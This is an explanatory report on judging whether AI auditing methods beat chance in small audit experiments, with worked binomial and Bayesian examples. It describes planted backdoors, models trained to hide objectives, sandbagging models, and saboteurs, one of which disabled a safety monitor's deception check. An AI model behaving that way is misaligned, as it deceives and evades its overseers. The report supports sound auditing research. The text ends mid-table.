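# How to judge whether an AI auditing method beats chance when it has been tested on only a few dozen trials

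## What an audit experiment measures, and the example used throughout

An AI model can pass every ordinary test and still have a behaviour that its users don't know about. A language model might promote one brand of detergent in its laundry advice. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, might mislabel any picture that contains a certain mark. Such behaviour can arise by accident during training, or someone can add it on purpose. An auditing method is any procedure, tool or team that tries to tell whether a model has a hidden behaviour, or what that behaviour is. Some methods consist of talking to the model, while others analyse its internal activity mathematically.

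An audit experiment tests auditing methods on models in which the experimenters have planted a hidden behaviour, so they know the right answer. The result is usually a count, such as 11 correct answers out of 15. With so few attempts, it is hard to tell whether the method works or guessing would have done about as well.

### Why researchers plant the behaviour

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model from ordinary use, no one can tell whether the model is clean or the auditor missed something. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting a known behaviour in the model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic gave this reason for doing so. Its researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the automated grader used in training, including things the grader rewarded by mistake, such as adding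 chocolate to an omelette recipe. They also trained the model not to admit this. Because they knew the objective, they had clear criteria for marking the reports of the teams that then investigated the model.

A model with a planted behaviour is a tampered model, and a model without one is a clean model. Many papers call tampered models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals used in biology, and, as with those animals, results from them may not hold outside the laboratory. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined a published collection of tampered models and found that the planting had damaged them in other ways. The models reached 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of general conversation, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one common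 auditing tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A score from an audit experiment therefore describes how well a method works on models tampered with in a particular way. Beating chance on such models is a first requirement, and there is little reason to trust a method on models from ordinary use if it fails to meet it.

Audit experiments come in three common formats. In the pair format, the auditor receives two models, one tampered with and one clean, and picks the one that looks tampered with, so each pair gives one right or wrong answer. In the set format, the auditor receives several models, any of which may have been tampered with, and labels every one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used five models, three of them trained to sabotage their developer's work. A researcher using the output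 of an automated auditor labelled all five correctly within two hours. In the free-text format, the auditor describes the hidden behaviour without a list to choose from, and a person or an LLM judge (a language model used for marking) decides whether the description matches the planted behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the auditor was itself a language model and could also conclude that there was nothing to find.

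### Why there are so few trials

Tampered models take work to make. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them for *AuditBench*, with 14 different behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, and noted that earlier work had supplied only a handful. To plant a behaviour, they generated either 3,000 conversations that displayed it or 40,000 documents that described it, and trained a model on them. They then trained the model again so that it would not simply disclose the behaviour when an auditor asked.

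Auditing also takes work, especially when people do it. In Anthropic's audit, described in full by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, four teams investigated the same model. The fastest needed an hour and a half of one researcher's time. The slowest spent more than 70 researcher-hours without finding the model's objective, but unlike the others, it could only talk to the model and had no access to the training data. The other three teams succeeded. Only four teams took part, and Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from comparing them.

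Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, ran into the same limit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They gave an auditing team five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests of ability. The team had 160 person-hours, and later 80 more in which it could also train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Counting an earlier practice game, the project used ten models and a single auditing team, which Taylor and colleagues judged too little for any statistical guarantee. The team could not have added trials by auditing the same models again, because an audit is no longer blind once the auditors know the answer.

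Automated auditors ease the shortage but don't end it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which gives hundreds of verdicts, but running an auditor 16 times on one model is not the same as testing it on 16 models. Some tests of automated auditors are also small. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

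### Trials, accuracy and chance

A trial is one verdict that the experimenters can mark right or wrong, such as a verdict on one pair of models. Accuracy is the share of trials in which the verdict was right. The results show the method's accuracy in the trials that were run. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar trials. Whether the method works depends only on its true accuracy, which nobody ever observes directly.

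The chance level is the share of trials that a method with no information about the hidden behaviour would get right on average. When an auditor must choose between two models, the chance level is one half, because a coin toss would pick the right one half the time. When the auditor must find the one tampered model among four, it is one quarter. In a free-text audit, it depends heavily on how leniently the judge marks answers.

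Coin flips give the right answer half the time on average, but the score varies from run to run. In a run of ten pairs, they give seven or more correct answers about one time in six. In a run of a hundred pairs, they give seventy or more only about once in 25,000 runs. An accuracy of 70% is therefore weak evidence that a method beats chance after ten trials, but very hard to attribute to luck after a hundred.

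The first thing to check about any score is how often guessing would do at least as well, a probability statisticians call the p-value. Guessing may mean flipping a coin or something else, depending on the experiment's format. If guessing would often match the score, the experiment has not shown that the method detects anything, but it has not shown that the method detects nothing either. For example, a method whose true accuracy is 70% will quite often score six out of ten, and so will a coin, so ten trials are too few to tell them apart.

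### Round 1 of *Who's the Evil Twin?*

The example in this report is an experiment with image classifiers. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team planted behaviours in models and a blue team audited them. Two of the six rounds used image classifiers and four used language models. The language-model rounds mostly ended in descriptions such as "weak evidence" or "no discernible pattern", which can't be scored as right or wrong. Round 1 produced scores for five auditing methods on the same task.

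That task used the pair format. Both models in a pair were convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, trained to sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection with ten categories. The red team trained the clean model on the original photographs. For the other model, it pasted a small red triangle into the upper left corner of 20% of the training pictures and labelled all of those "truck". This gave the model a backdoor, a response that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Adding the triangle to a picture of a deer, for example, would usually change the model's answer from "deer" to "truck". The trigger worked about nine times out of ten. On ordinary pictures, the accuracy of the two models differed by only 0.4% on average, so a routine performance test would not have revealed which one had been tampered with.

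The blue team had the ordinary photographs but did not know about the triangle. It received hints in stages and used four of them: that one model's training data was poisoned, that the model's internal feature maps might be worth examining, the average colour values of the poisoned and clean data, and how often each category occurred in both. The category frequencies were the most informative hint, because trucks made up 27.95% of the poisoned data and 10% of the clean data, so trucks were the category to watch.

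The five methods look for different symptoms, but each ends with the blue team naming one model of the pair.

- Crosscoder model diffing trains an extra network to describe the internal activity of both models in a common set of features, and then examines how strongly the features peculiar to one model affect its output for "truck".
- Integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer, and the blue team named the model with the higher average error and variance in these estimates; in an ablation variant, it deleted the most important pixels step by step and compared how the two models' confidence fell.
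- Gaussian noising adds more and more random noise to the pictures and picks the model whose performance departs further from that of a reference model, which the blue team had trained on clean data.
- MELBO searches for small changes to a model's internal activity that alter its output as much as possible, and picks the model for which these changes look less like those found in the clean reference model.
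- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, alters the pixels of a picture slightly so as to push a model towards a chosen wrong category, and picks the model that is easier to fool.

The paper's description of FGSM contains a mistake. The formula selects the model with the higher loss, which is harder to fool, but the stated idea and the worked example both select the model with the lower loss. The list above follows the idea and the example.

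| Method | Version | Result | Number of trials given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder model diffing | output for "truck" | 9 of 15 correct | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | average error and variance | 11 of 15 correct | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | ablation | 8 of 15 correct | 15 |
| Gaussian noising | all categories | 0.58 | none |
| Gaussian noising | trucks only | 0.54 | none |
| MELBO | single version | 0.43 | 50 |
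| FGSM | all target categories | 0.82 | 50 |
| FGSM | trucks as the only target | 1.00 | 50 |

Balappanawar and colleagues also ran FGSM changing only one colour channel at a time. Accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.84 when all categories were targets, and stayed at 1.00 when trucks were the only target.

The paper does not make clear how many model pairs round 1 contained. Its outline of the round lists 10, but the scores for crosscoders and integrated gradients are out of 15, which cannot come from 10 pairs with one verdict each. It reports 50 pairs for MELBO and FGSM and gives no number for Gaussian noising. An earlier draft, *Near Zero-Knowledge Detection of Undesired Behavior* (2025), written within SPAR, the research programme that hosted the work, has the same mixture of 10, 15 and 50. The red team may have trained more pairs as the round went on, with some methods never tested on the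 later ones, but neither text explains the discrepancy. The number of pairs matters because an accuracy of 0.60 is weaker evidence when it comes from 15 trials than when it comes from 50.

Balappanawar and colleagues called Gaussian noising near-random and MELBO worse than random chance. They saw a strong correlation in the 11 out of 15 from integrated gradients and "mixed results" in the 8 out of 15 from its ablation variant, a difference of three verdicts. Their abstract describes FGSM's perfect score as "very promising", and so does *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the version of the paper listed on the International Conference on Machine Learning website. Round 1 does not include a test of any of these scores against guessing, or a range of uncertainty around them.

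Guessing by coin flip would average 0.50 in every row of the table. Seven of the eight results are above 0.50 and one is below. The question is which of the five methods beat chance.

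## Working out what guessing would score

A coin toss picks the tampered model of a pair half the time, however the experimenters arranged the pairs. An auditing method with no information about the hidden behaviour may do better or worse than that. For example, if it tends to name the first model, its score depends on how often the experimenters put the tampered model first. The chance level therefore depends on the rules of the experiment, and two similar audits can have different chance levels.

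### One verdict at a time

Suppose that each pair consists of a model A and a model B. An uninformed method names A in a share *a* of the pairs, and the tampered model is A in a share *q* of them. Because the method's choice has nothing to do with the truth, its accuracy will on average be

*a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*).

If *q* is one half, guessing scores one half whatever the value of *a*. If *q* is 0.7, a method that names A nine times out of ten scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 without detecting anything. Experimenters can make the chance level one half by tossing a coin for the order of each pair. Likewise, if they put one tampered model in a random position among *k* models, any way of guessing is right 1/*k* of the time.

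Some audits ask for a verdict on a single item, as Redwood Research did in a 2026 test of how well auditors spot sabotage in machine-learning code. Each codebase had a 50% chance of containing sabotage, so random guessing scores 0.50. With unequal numbers of tampered and clean items, always giving the more common verdict would score more than half. If there are no clean items, an auditor who always answers yes to "is anything wrong?" is always right, so the chance level for that question is 100%. Taylor and Bloom, in a commentary on the UK sandbagging audit, point out that Anthropic's audit of hidden objectives had a blinded team but no benign models. The teams in that audit could earn credit only by describing the objective, and experimenters have to measure the chance level of a free-text answer.

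### Labelling a whole set of models

The score expected from guessing is less obvious when an auditor labels several models at once. In the January 2026 audit by Treutlein and colleagues, a researcher correctly labelled three saboteurs and two benign models. All five were variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs had learned from examples of sabotage, such as deleting a project's test data while pretending to tidy up. The researcher worked from about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and summaries, that an automated agent supplied.

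An auditor who tossed a coin for each of the five models would have a 1/2 chance of being right each time, and so a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32 chance of a perfect score. An auditor who knows that there are exactly three saboteurs only has to pick the right three. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to pick three models in order. This counts each trio six times, once for each possible order, so there are 60 / 6 = 10 distinct trios. A random pick therefore has a 1/10 chance of a perfect score.

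The statistician Ronald Fisher used this kind of counting in the 1930s for an experiment with tea. A scientist named Muriel Bristol said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In Fisher's design, she would get eight cups in random order, knowing that four had milk first and four had tea first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so guessing gets every cup right 1 time in 70. If she had not known how many there were of each kind, guessing by coin toss would have got every cup right only 1 time in 256.

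Fisher also considered what would happen if the taster mixed up one cup of each kind. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to do that and one way to get every cup right, so guessing does at least this well in 17 cases out of 70. According to the magazine Distillations, which gives this as about 1 in 4, Fisher concluded that eight cups were too few and that twelve would make a better trial. With six cups of each kind, there are 924 possible choices, and only 37 of them contain at most one such mix-up. Guessing would then do at least this well 4% of the time instead of 24%.

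For the saboteur audit, the odds of guessing a perfect score depend on the rules that Treutlein and colleagues gave the auditor before the game. The chance is 1 in 10 if the rules disclosed that there were three saboteurs, and 1 in 32 if they did not and the auditor tossed coins. An auditor who hadn't been told the number might still suppose that a set of five contains either two or three saboteurs, since experimenters like a balanced design. That leaves 20 possible labellings, and a 1 in 20 chance of guessing the right one. Quoting odds for a result of this kind therefore requires first finding out what the auditor knew about the numbers.

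Knowing the number of saboteurs also changes which scores are possible. An auditor who must name exactly three saboteurs can't make just one mistake, because wrongly accusing a benign model means missing a saboteur.

| Correct labels out of five | Independent coin tosses | Random pick of three, when three are saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 (3%) | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| 4 | 5 in 32 (16%) | impossible |
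| 3 | 10 in 32 (31%) | 6 in 10 (60%) |
| 2 | 10 in 32 (31%) | impossible |
| 1 | 5 in 32 (16%) | 3 in 10 (30%) |
| 0 | 1 in 32 (3%) | impossible |

The count of correct labels understates the evidence in this audit. The researcher also found transcripts of each of the three models openly committing sabotage, which guessing would not produce. In one, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor made it stop checking for deception.

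The researcher and the automated agent achieved the perfect score together. On its own, the agent found only one of the three saboteurs, the one with the most blatant training examples. If its overall scores are treated as verdicts, it labelled three of the five models correctly, and coin tosses do at least that well half the time. The agent had collected incriminating material on the other two saboteurs, and it nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence, because all five models, including the benign ones, behaved erratically fairly often. The researcher caught the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

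The same counting helps in judging a bad result. Taylor and colleagues say their auditing team did worse than chance, with one correct label out of five in the first phase and two in the second. Two of the five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In the first phase the team accused four models and cleared one, which turned out to be a sandbagger. A team that cleared one model at random and accused the rest would make the same mistake, and score one out of five, 2 times in 5. In the second phase the team accused three models. Three random accusations give exactly two correct labels 6 times in 10, more often than any other score. Both results are below the average for guessing, but guessing produces them so often that they are no evidence that the team was worse than a guesser.

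### Beating chance without detecting the behaviour

These odds assume that an uninformed auditor has no clues to the right answer. But the way experimenters make a model often leaves other traces in it, and a method that detects these traces can score far above chance.

This happened in round 4 of *Who's the Evil Twin?*, where the red team trained a small language model to recommend invented cures for incurable diseases. The team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes relatively little compute because it leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small modules added to them. The clean model had no such modules, so the blue team could identify model A as the tampered one with high confidence as soon as it compared the two architectures.

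The blue team was right, but its answer would have been just as right if the modules had taught model A some unrelated behaviour. The team still didn't know what the hidden behaviour was. It ran the modules at eleven strengths, from zero to full, while asking for a news article about astronomy, and saw no meaningful pattern. It noticed the behaviour only after a hint pointed it to stories about cancer patients, in which model A nearly always had the patient recover.

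No significance test would expose this problem, because such a test can rule out luck but can't show what the method responded to. If the red team had built 50 pairs in the same way, looking for LoRA modules would have identified the tampered model all 50 times, which coin tosses would do about once in a million billion attempts.

Balappanawar and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call an "unintended architectural asymmetry". In round 5 the red team avoided LoRA and retrained the last two layers of the model directly. That removed the extra modules, but the blue team could still see that the weights of those layers differed between the two models. This difference doesn't show which model was tampered with unless the clean one is an untouched copy of a publicly available model. In that case, the auditor can check which of the two matches the original.

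Labels can also leak the answer. The tampered model was A in rounds 4 and 5 and B in round 6. Three rounds are too few to show a pattern, but such patterns arise easily, for instance when a script always saves the tampered model first. A program that compares two suspicion scores must name one model even when the scores are equal, and it may name whichever comes first. If the tampered model usually comes first, every tie is likely to count as a success by accident.

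Hints are a third source of undeserved credit, and how much they reveal depends on the question. Suppose the auditor in round 1 had to name the picture category that the backdoor produces. Without a hint, a guess among ten categories would be right 1 time in 10. The fourth hint listed the category frequencies, which revealed the answer. It also revealed how much of the data the red team had altered, a figure they had kept for a later hint. Trucks made up 27.95% of the poisoned data. If a share *s* of the pictures got the label "truck" and the usual 10% of the rest were trucks, then *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*) = 0.2795, so *s* is almost exactly 20%.

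None of this changes the chance level for the question the blue team answered, which was which model in each pair had been tampered with. Someone who never looks at the models would still get half the pairs right on average, provided the order is random. But the hint makes crude methods possible. For example, an auditor could add noise to some pictures and pick the model that labels more of them "truck". FGSM reached its perfect score only once the blue team restricted it to trucks. To find out how much of that score is due to FGSM, one would have to test a crude method with the same hint and compare the scores.

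In free-text audits, a hint can supply most of a correct answer. One hint in round 5 suggested that a model might have learned "to subtly influence consumer behavior in specific contexts". The planted behaviour was promoting the detergent Tide. Someone who read the hint but never opened either model could write "it secretly advertises a product", and a lenient judge might mark that correct.

### Removing the giveaways

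Random labels cost almost nothing. Fisher wanted the order of the cups to come from cards, dice or a roulette wheel, and not from a person's idea of an arbitrary order. In an audit experiment, a script can draw a random order for each pair, keep the key away from the auditors and replace any telling file names. The experimenters can also run the method on each pair a second time with A and B swapped. A method that responds to the models will change its letter, while one that names A both times is responding to the position. (The second run is a check on the method and doesn't count as an extra trial.)

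Matching the models takes more work. In round 4, the red team could have given the clean model LoRA modules too, trained on the same number of medical questions with correct answers. Taylor and colleagues partly matched their models. Their red team trained harmless oddities, which they call distractor behaviours, into two of the three benign models and one of the two sandbagging ones. One benign model and one sandbagger both overused double negatives, so auditors could not tell whether a model was sandbagging from that habit or from extra training alone. The third benign model was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, which disguised its size.

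That set still contained a clue, because both sandbagging models were made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the three benign models were made from three different originals. An auditor who worked out which models shared an original could have sorted all five without testing any of them for sandbagging. The rules prevented this by forbidding the team to deduce the original models or compare the untrusted models with one another. Such rules work as long as the auditors follow them, but including a benign model made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would have removed the clue.

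The choice of benign models can decide the result. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the saboteurs "would have been trivial" if the benign models had behaved as well as publicly released Claude models. The automated agent would then have succeeded without human help. But the benign models in the audit scored clearly worse than the released version, so comparing them with it would have made them look suspicious too.

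Anthropic describes a similar case in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier exercise, its automated audit rated each of four subtly misaligned models as less well aligned than its own clean counterpart. Random guessing would do this 1 time in 16. A brief human review found highly concerning behaviour in all four misaligned models, but it also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four clean models, as a side effect of their training. An auditor who flagged every model with concerning behaviour as misaligned would have flagged all eight and been right on four.

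Experimenters can't foresee every giveaway, so it helps to run the method on some pairs in which both models are clean. A method that responds only to the planted behaviour can't tell these models apart, so if their order is random, it should name A and B about equally often. If it names the same letter in ten such pairs out of ten, something other than the behaviour is driving its choices, because ten coin tosses all land the same way only 1 time in 512. Experimenters can also test for a particular giveaway by building it into one of the two clean models. For example, if a method keeps naming the clean model that has LoRA modules, it is detecting the modules.

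Round 1 would benefit from a test of this kind. Its two models had the same architecture, so there was no giveaway like the one in round 4. But the tampered model was trained on almost three times as many pictures labelled "truck", and that alone might make it easier to push towards "truck". The effect may be small, because all the extra labels were on pictures with the red triangle. A suitable control would be a pair of clean models, one of them trained on data with 28% genuine trucks and no triangles. If FGSM picked that model every time, that would be evidence that it detects an excess of trucks, and the backdoor might have had little to do with its perfect score.

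## Testing a count of correct answers against guessing

In round 1, the blue team used integrated gradients and picked the tampered model in 11 of 15 pairs. The exact binomial test gives the probability of getting at least that many right by tossing a coin. It requires only the number of trials, the number of correct verdicts and the chance level.

### From coin tosses to a p-value

Fifteen coin tosses can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different sequences of right and wrong verdicts, all equally likely. A sequence with exactly 11 right verdicts has four wrong ones, and there are (15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1,365 ways to choose which four. The same method gives 455 sequences with 12 right verdicts, 105 with 13, 15 with 14, and one with 15. Adding these to the 1,365 gives 1,941 sequences with at least 11 right verdicts. The p-value of the result is the probability of guessing at least 11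 right, which is 1,941 / 32,768 = 0.059, or about 1 in 17.

The sum includes scores above 11 because any exact score is unlikely when there are many trials. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give exactly 50 heads only 8% of the time, even though 50 is the most likely count.

For *n* trials and a chance level of *c*, the probability of guessing *k* or more right is

P(*k* or more) = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *c*ⁱ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

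Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*, and the rest of the expression is the probability of any one sequence with *i* right verdicts. In a spreadsheet, =1-BINOM.DIST(10, 15, 0.5, TRUE) gives the p-value for 11 out of 15. The first number is 10 because the function returns the probability of 10 or fewer right verdicts, and subtracting that from 1 leaves the probability of 11 or more. Entering 11 by mistake gives 0.018, which is the p-value for 12 out of 15.

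Textbooks often replace the binomial formula with a bell curve, which is easier to compute by hand. With few trials, this can change whether a result counts as better than chance. For 11 correct answers out of 15, the simplest version of the bell-curve test gives a p-value of 0.035, while the binomial formula gives 0.059.

If the order of each pair was random, the result holds for any set of 15 verdicts, even "A" every time, because 1,941 of the 32,768 possible answer keys match any given set in 11 or more places. Each trial needs its own coin toss. Repeated runs on one pair share a toss, so they have to be analyzed differently, as a later section on related trials explains.

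The crosscoder got 9 out of 15 right, and coin tosses would do at least that well 30% of the time (p = 0.30). The ablation variant of integrated gradients got 8 out of 15, which coin tosses would match or beat half the time (p = 0.50). Balappanawar and colleagues don't report how many pairs they used to test Gaussian noising, but its accuracies of 0.58 and 0.54 are both consistent with 50 pairs. If there were 50, the method got 29 right using all categories (p = 0.16) and 27 using only trucks (p = 0.34).

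FGSM's accuracy of 0.82 with all categories as targets means 41 correct out of 50. Guessing would do at least that well about 3 times in a million. The team also used FGSM in round 2 and lists an accuracy of 1.00 in its summary of results. But the team mentions only one pair of models in its description of that round, and guessing would get one pair right half the time.

### The smallest score that passes

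Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces this convention to two incompatible ideas. Ronald Fisher at first used 0.05 to mark results that deserved further attention, and later preferred to report the p-value itself as a measure of evidence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule fixed in advance that would limit how often researchers reject a true hypothesis in the long run. In a test of an auditing method, such a rule limits how often a method that only guesses would pass.

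The table lists the fewest correct verdicts that give a p-value below 0.05, for picking one model of a pair (chance level 1/2) and for finding one tampered model among four (chance level 1/4).

| Trials | Correct needed, chance level 1/2 | p-value at that score | Correct needed, chance level 1/4 | p-value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 6 | 0.020 |
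| 15 | 12 | 0.018 | 8 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.049 | 13 | 0.022 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.040 | 16 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.032 | 19 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 59 | 0.044 | 33 | 0.045 |

At a chance level of one half, an experiment with fewer than five pairs can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, because even four out of four has a p-value of 1/16 = 0.0625. With 15 pairs a method needs 80% correct, and with 100 pairs it needs only 59%. The chance level also matters. Seven out of ten is weak evidence when guessing gets half right (p = 0.17) but strong evidence when guessing gets a quarter right (p = 0.004).

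The p-values in the table move in jumps because a score can only change by whole verdicts. With 15 pairs, the p-value is 0.059 for 11 correct and 0.018 for 12. A rule that lets at most 5% of guessers pass must therefore require 12 correct, which only 1.8% of guessers reach. This stricter threshold also makes it harder for a method that works to pass. Integrated gradients missed significance by one verdict, which is a poor reason to treat 11 and 12 as different in kind. Reporting both the count and the p-value avoids this by showing readers how close the result was.

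### How brain-decoding research adopted these thresholds

Researchers who decode brain signals faced the same problem earlier. They train a classifier to work out from a recording what a person saw, heard or intended to do, often with few recordings per person. Many used to compare its accuracy directly with 50%. In *Better than random?*, Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008) urged the field to account for the number of trials, and started with their own group's publications. In one of these, a method had scored 32.6% on one of eight participants, where there were four classes and the chance level was therefore 25%. They put the highest score that guessing would plausibly produce in that number of trials at 31.6%.

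Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 sets of random noise, split each into two arbitrary classes and trained standard classifiers to tell the classes apart. Although there was nothing to learn, some accuracies reached 70% or more when samples were small. Such high accuracies also occurred with other types of classifier and other ways of dividing the data between training and testing. Real recordings from just before the event that the classifier was supposed to identify gave similar results.

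Their remedy was the binomial formula, with a look-up table of thresholds for 20 to 500 trials. The table is easy to misread because its figures are labelled as minimal rates for significance, but the software function behind it returns the score that a result must exceed. For 20 trials and two classes, the table lists 70%, or 14 correct, which has a p-value of 0.058. The first significant score is 15. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of speech decoding, used the same function to get its threshold of 58.75% for 80 trials. That is 47 correct, and guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

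*A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding* (Olivares and Schettini, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining the threshold as the smallest count whose p-value is at most 0.05. Its classifiers had to tell from brain recordings which of three vowels a person had heard. With a chance level of one third, the threshold was 115 correct out of 300 trials, or 61 out of 150 for the one participant who left early. The classifiers reached it for all 20 participants, with accuracies between 63% and 73%. Olivares and Schettini did not apply the 300-trial threshold to their highest accuracy, 90%, because it came from the best of several small test portions. When they tested classifiers on people whose recordings were not used in training, accuracy was 33.08%, almost exactly chance.

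Brain researchers also found that binomial p-values can come out too small under cross-validation, in which each portion of the data is used in turn for testing while the rest is used for training. This happens because the resulting verdicts are not independent. Course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) recommend a permutation test instead. Researchers shuffle the true labels many times, repeat the whole cross-validation each time, and count how often the shuffled data give a score at least as good as the real data. Auditors need a permutation test if they train a detector on some of their tampered and clean models and test it on the others in rotation. The binomial test is enough for a method that they fixed before seeing any of the answers.

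### One-sided tests, two-sided tests and scores below chance

All the p-values so far are one-sided: they count only results at least as good as the one observed. A two-sided test also counts results at least as far below the chance level. When the chance level is one half, this doubles the p-value, so 11 out of 15 goes from 0.059 to 0.12. The choice of test can determine whether a score is significant. Müller-Putz and colleagues judge 59 correct out of 100 to be no different from random because it lies within two-sided limits of 40.39% and 59.61%. A one-sided test of the same score gives a p-value of 0.044, which is significant.

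A one-sided test suits most audit experiments, because the aim is to find out whether a method beats guessing, and a score below chance would not count in its favour. It is not appropriate if the researchers would also have treated a low score as a finding. Suppose a method picks the wrong model in 40 pairs out of 50. Reversing its verdicts would give 40 correct, and the researchers might then present the reversed method as a success. Guessing could then produce an apparent success through either a very high or a very low score, so they need the two-sided test. They must choose the test before they see the score.

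Balappanawar and colleagues describe MELBO's score of 43% on 50 pairs as worse than chance. The score is below 50%, but it is weak evidence that the method itself does worse than guessing. No whole number of correct verdicts gives exactly 43%, since 21 is 42% and 22 is 44%. Random guessing would get 21 or fewer right 16% of the time, and 22 or fewer 24% of the time. Even a one-sided test for worse-than-chance performance would give a p-value below 0.05 only if MELBO got 18 or fewer right.

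A similar confusion can arise when researchers use "chance level" to mean the significance threshold. In *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025) tried to tell from brain recordings whether people were looking at painful or neutral scenes. Accuracy was 61% in cross-validation but 50.3% on recordings from a later session. They describe the later result as significantly lower than chance, but they compared it with an average significance threshold of 56.5%, which depends on the number of trials. The chance level is 50% however many trials there are, so 50.3% is about what guessing would be expected to score.

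Some procedures push scores below chance. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) studied such scores in brain data with small samples and weak effects. Suppose auditors have ten tampered and ten clean models, set one aside at a time and train a detector on the other 19. If the detector finds no signal and just predicts the more common kind in its training set, it will score 0 out of 20, because setting aside a tampered model leaves more clean ones, and vice versa. A score far below chance is therefore a reason to check the procedure before drawing conclusions about the method.

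### What a p-value leaves open

The p-value of 0.059 for integrated gradients is the probability that a guessing method would score at least this high, not the probability that the method was guessing. Calculating the second probability requires knowing how many methods of this kind work. Suppose researchers test 1,000 methods on 15 pairs each, and 900 are guessing while 100 have a true accuracy of 80%. About 16 of the guessing methods and 65 of the working ones will get 12 or more right. About a fifth of the methods with these scores are therefore guessing, although each has a p-value of 0.018 or less.

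The mistake is common even among experts. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants in total. In one study, participants judged six false statements about a significant result, including the claim that it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. Every psychology student and 80% of the people who taught research methods accepted at least one of the statements.

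The American Statistical Association warns against such misreadings in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). A p-value near 0.05 is by itself only weak evidence against guessing, and a large p-value is not evidence for guessing. The second point applies to Gaussian noising, which Balappanawar and colleagues concluded "likely did not pick up on any real anomalous behavior", partly because its accuracy fell when they considered only trucks. If there were 50 pairs, that fall amounted to two verdicts, and a method with a true accuracy of 60% would get 29 or fewer of the 50 right nearly half the time.

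Counting verdicts also discards information, because Gaussian noising gives each model a numerical score and the verdict records only which of the two scores is higher. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues point out in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* that testing a classifier's accuracy can miss differences that a direct statistical comparison would find. A test that used the size of the gap between the scores might find a difference between tampered and clean models that the count misses.

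The p-value doesn't measure how accurate a method is. With enough pairs, a method that is right 51% of the time will produce a tiny p-value. Judging accuracy requires an interval around the measured accuracy, which the next section covers.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian statisticians object that a p-value concerns only one hypothesis. A score of 11 out of 15 would be unusual for a guesser, but it may not be very typical of a working method either. Bayesians instead compare how well the two hypotheses, guessing and a working method, predict the observed score, and they call the ratio the Bayes factor. *Combine Statistical Thinking With Open Scientific Practice* (2018) explains that a factor of 2 means one hypothesis predicted the data twice as well as the other.

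Guessing gives exactly 11 out of 15 with probability 1,365 / 32,768 = 0.042. To get a matching figure for a working method, one must state in advance which accuracies it might have. One simple choice is to treat every true accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely. The calculation is easiest if one starts with the whole range from 0% to 100%, which gives each of the 16 possible scores a probability of 1/16. For a score of 11, 96% of that probability comes from accuracies above 50%. Restricting the range to the upper half doubles the weight on each remaining accuracy, so the probability of 11 out of 15 is 2 × 0.96 / 16 = 0.120.

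The Bayes factor is 0.120 / 0.042, or about 2.9 to 1 in favour of a real effect. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the method works is now 2.9 / 3.9, or 74%. If the method had seemed only 10% likely to work, the probability is now 24%. Both figures are well below the 94% that a reader might wrongly infer from a p-value of 0.059.

The table gives the same calculation for every round 1 result, assuming 50 pairs for Gaussian noising.

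| Method and version | Correct | One-sided p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11 of 15 | 0.059 | 2.9 to 1 for a real effect |
| Crosscoder | 9 of 15 | 0.30 | 1.6 to 1 for guessing |
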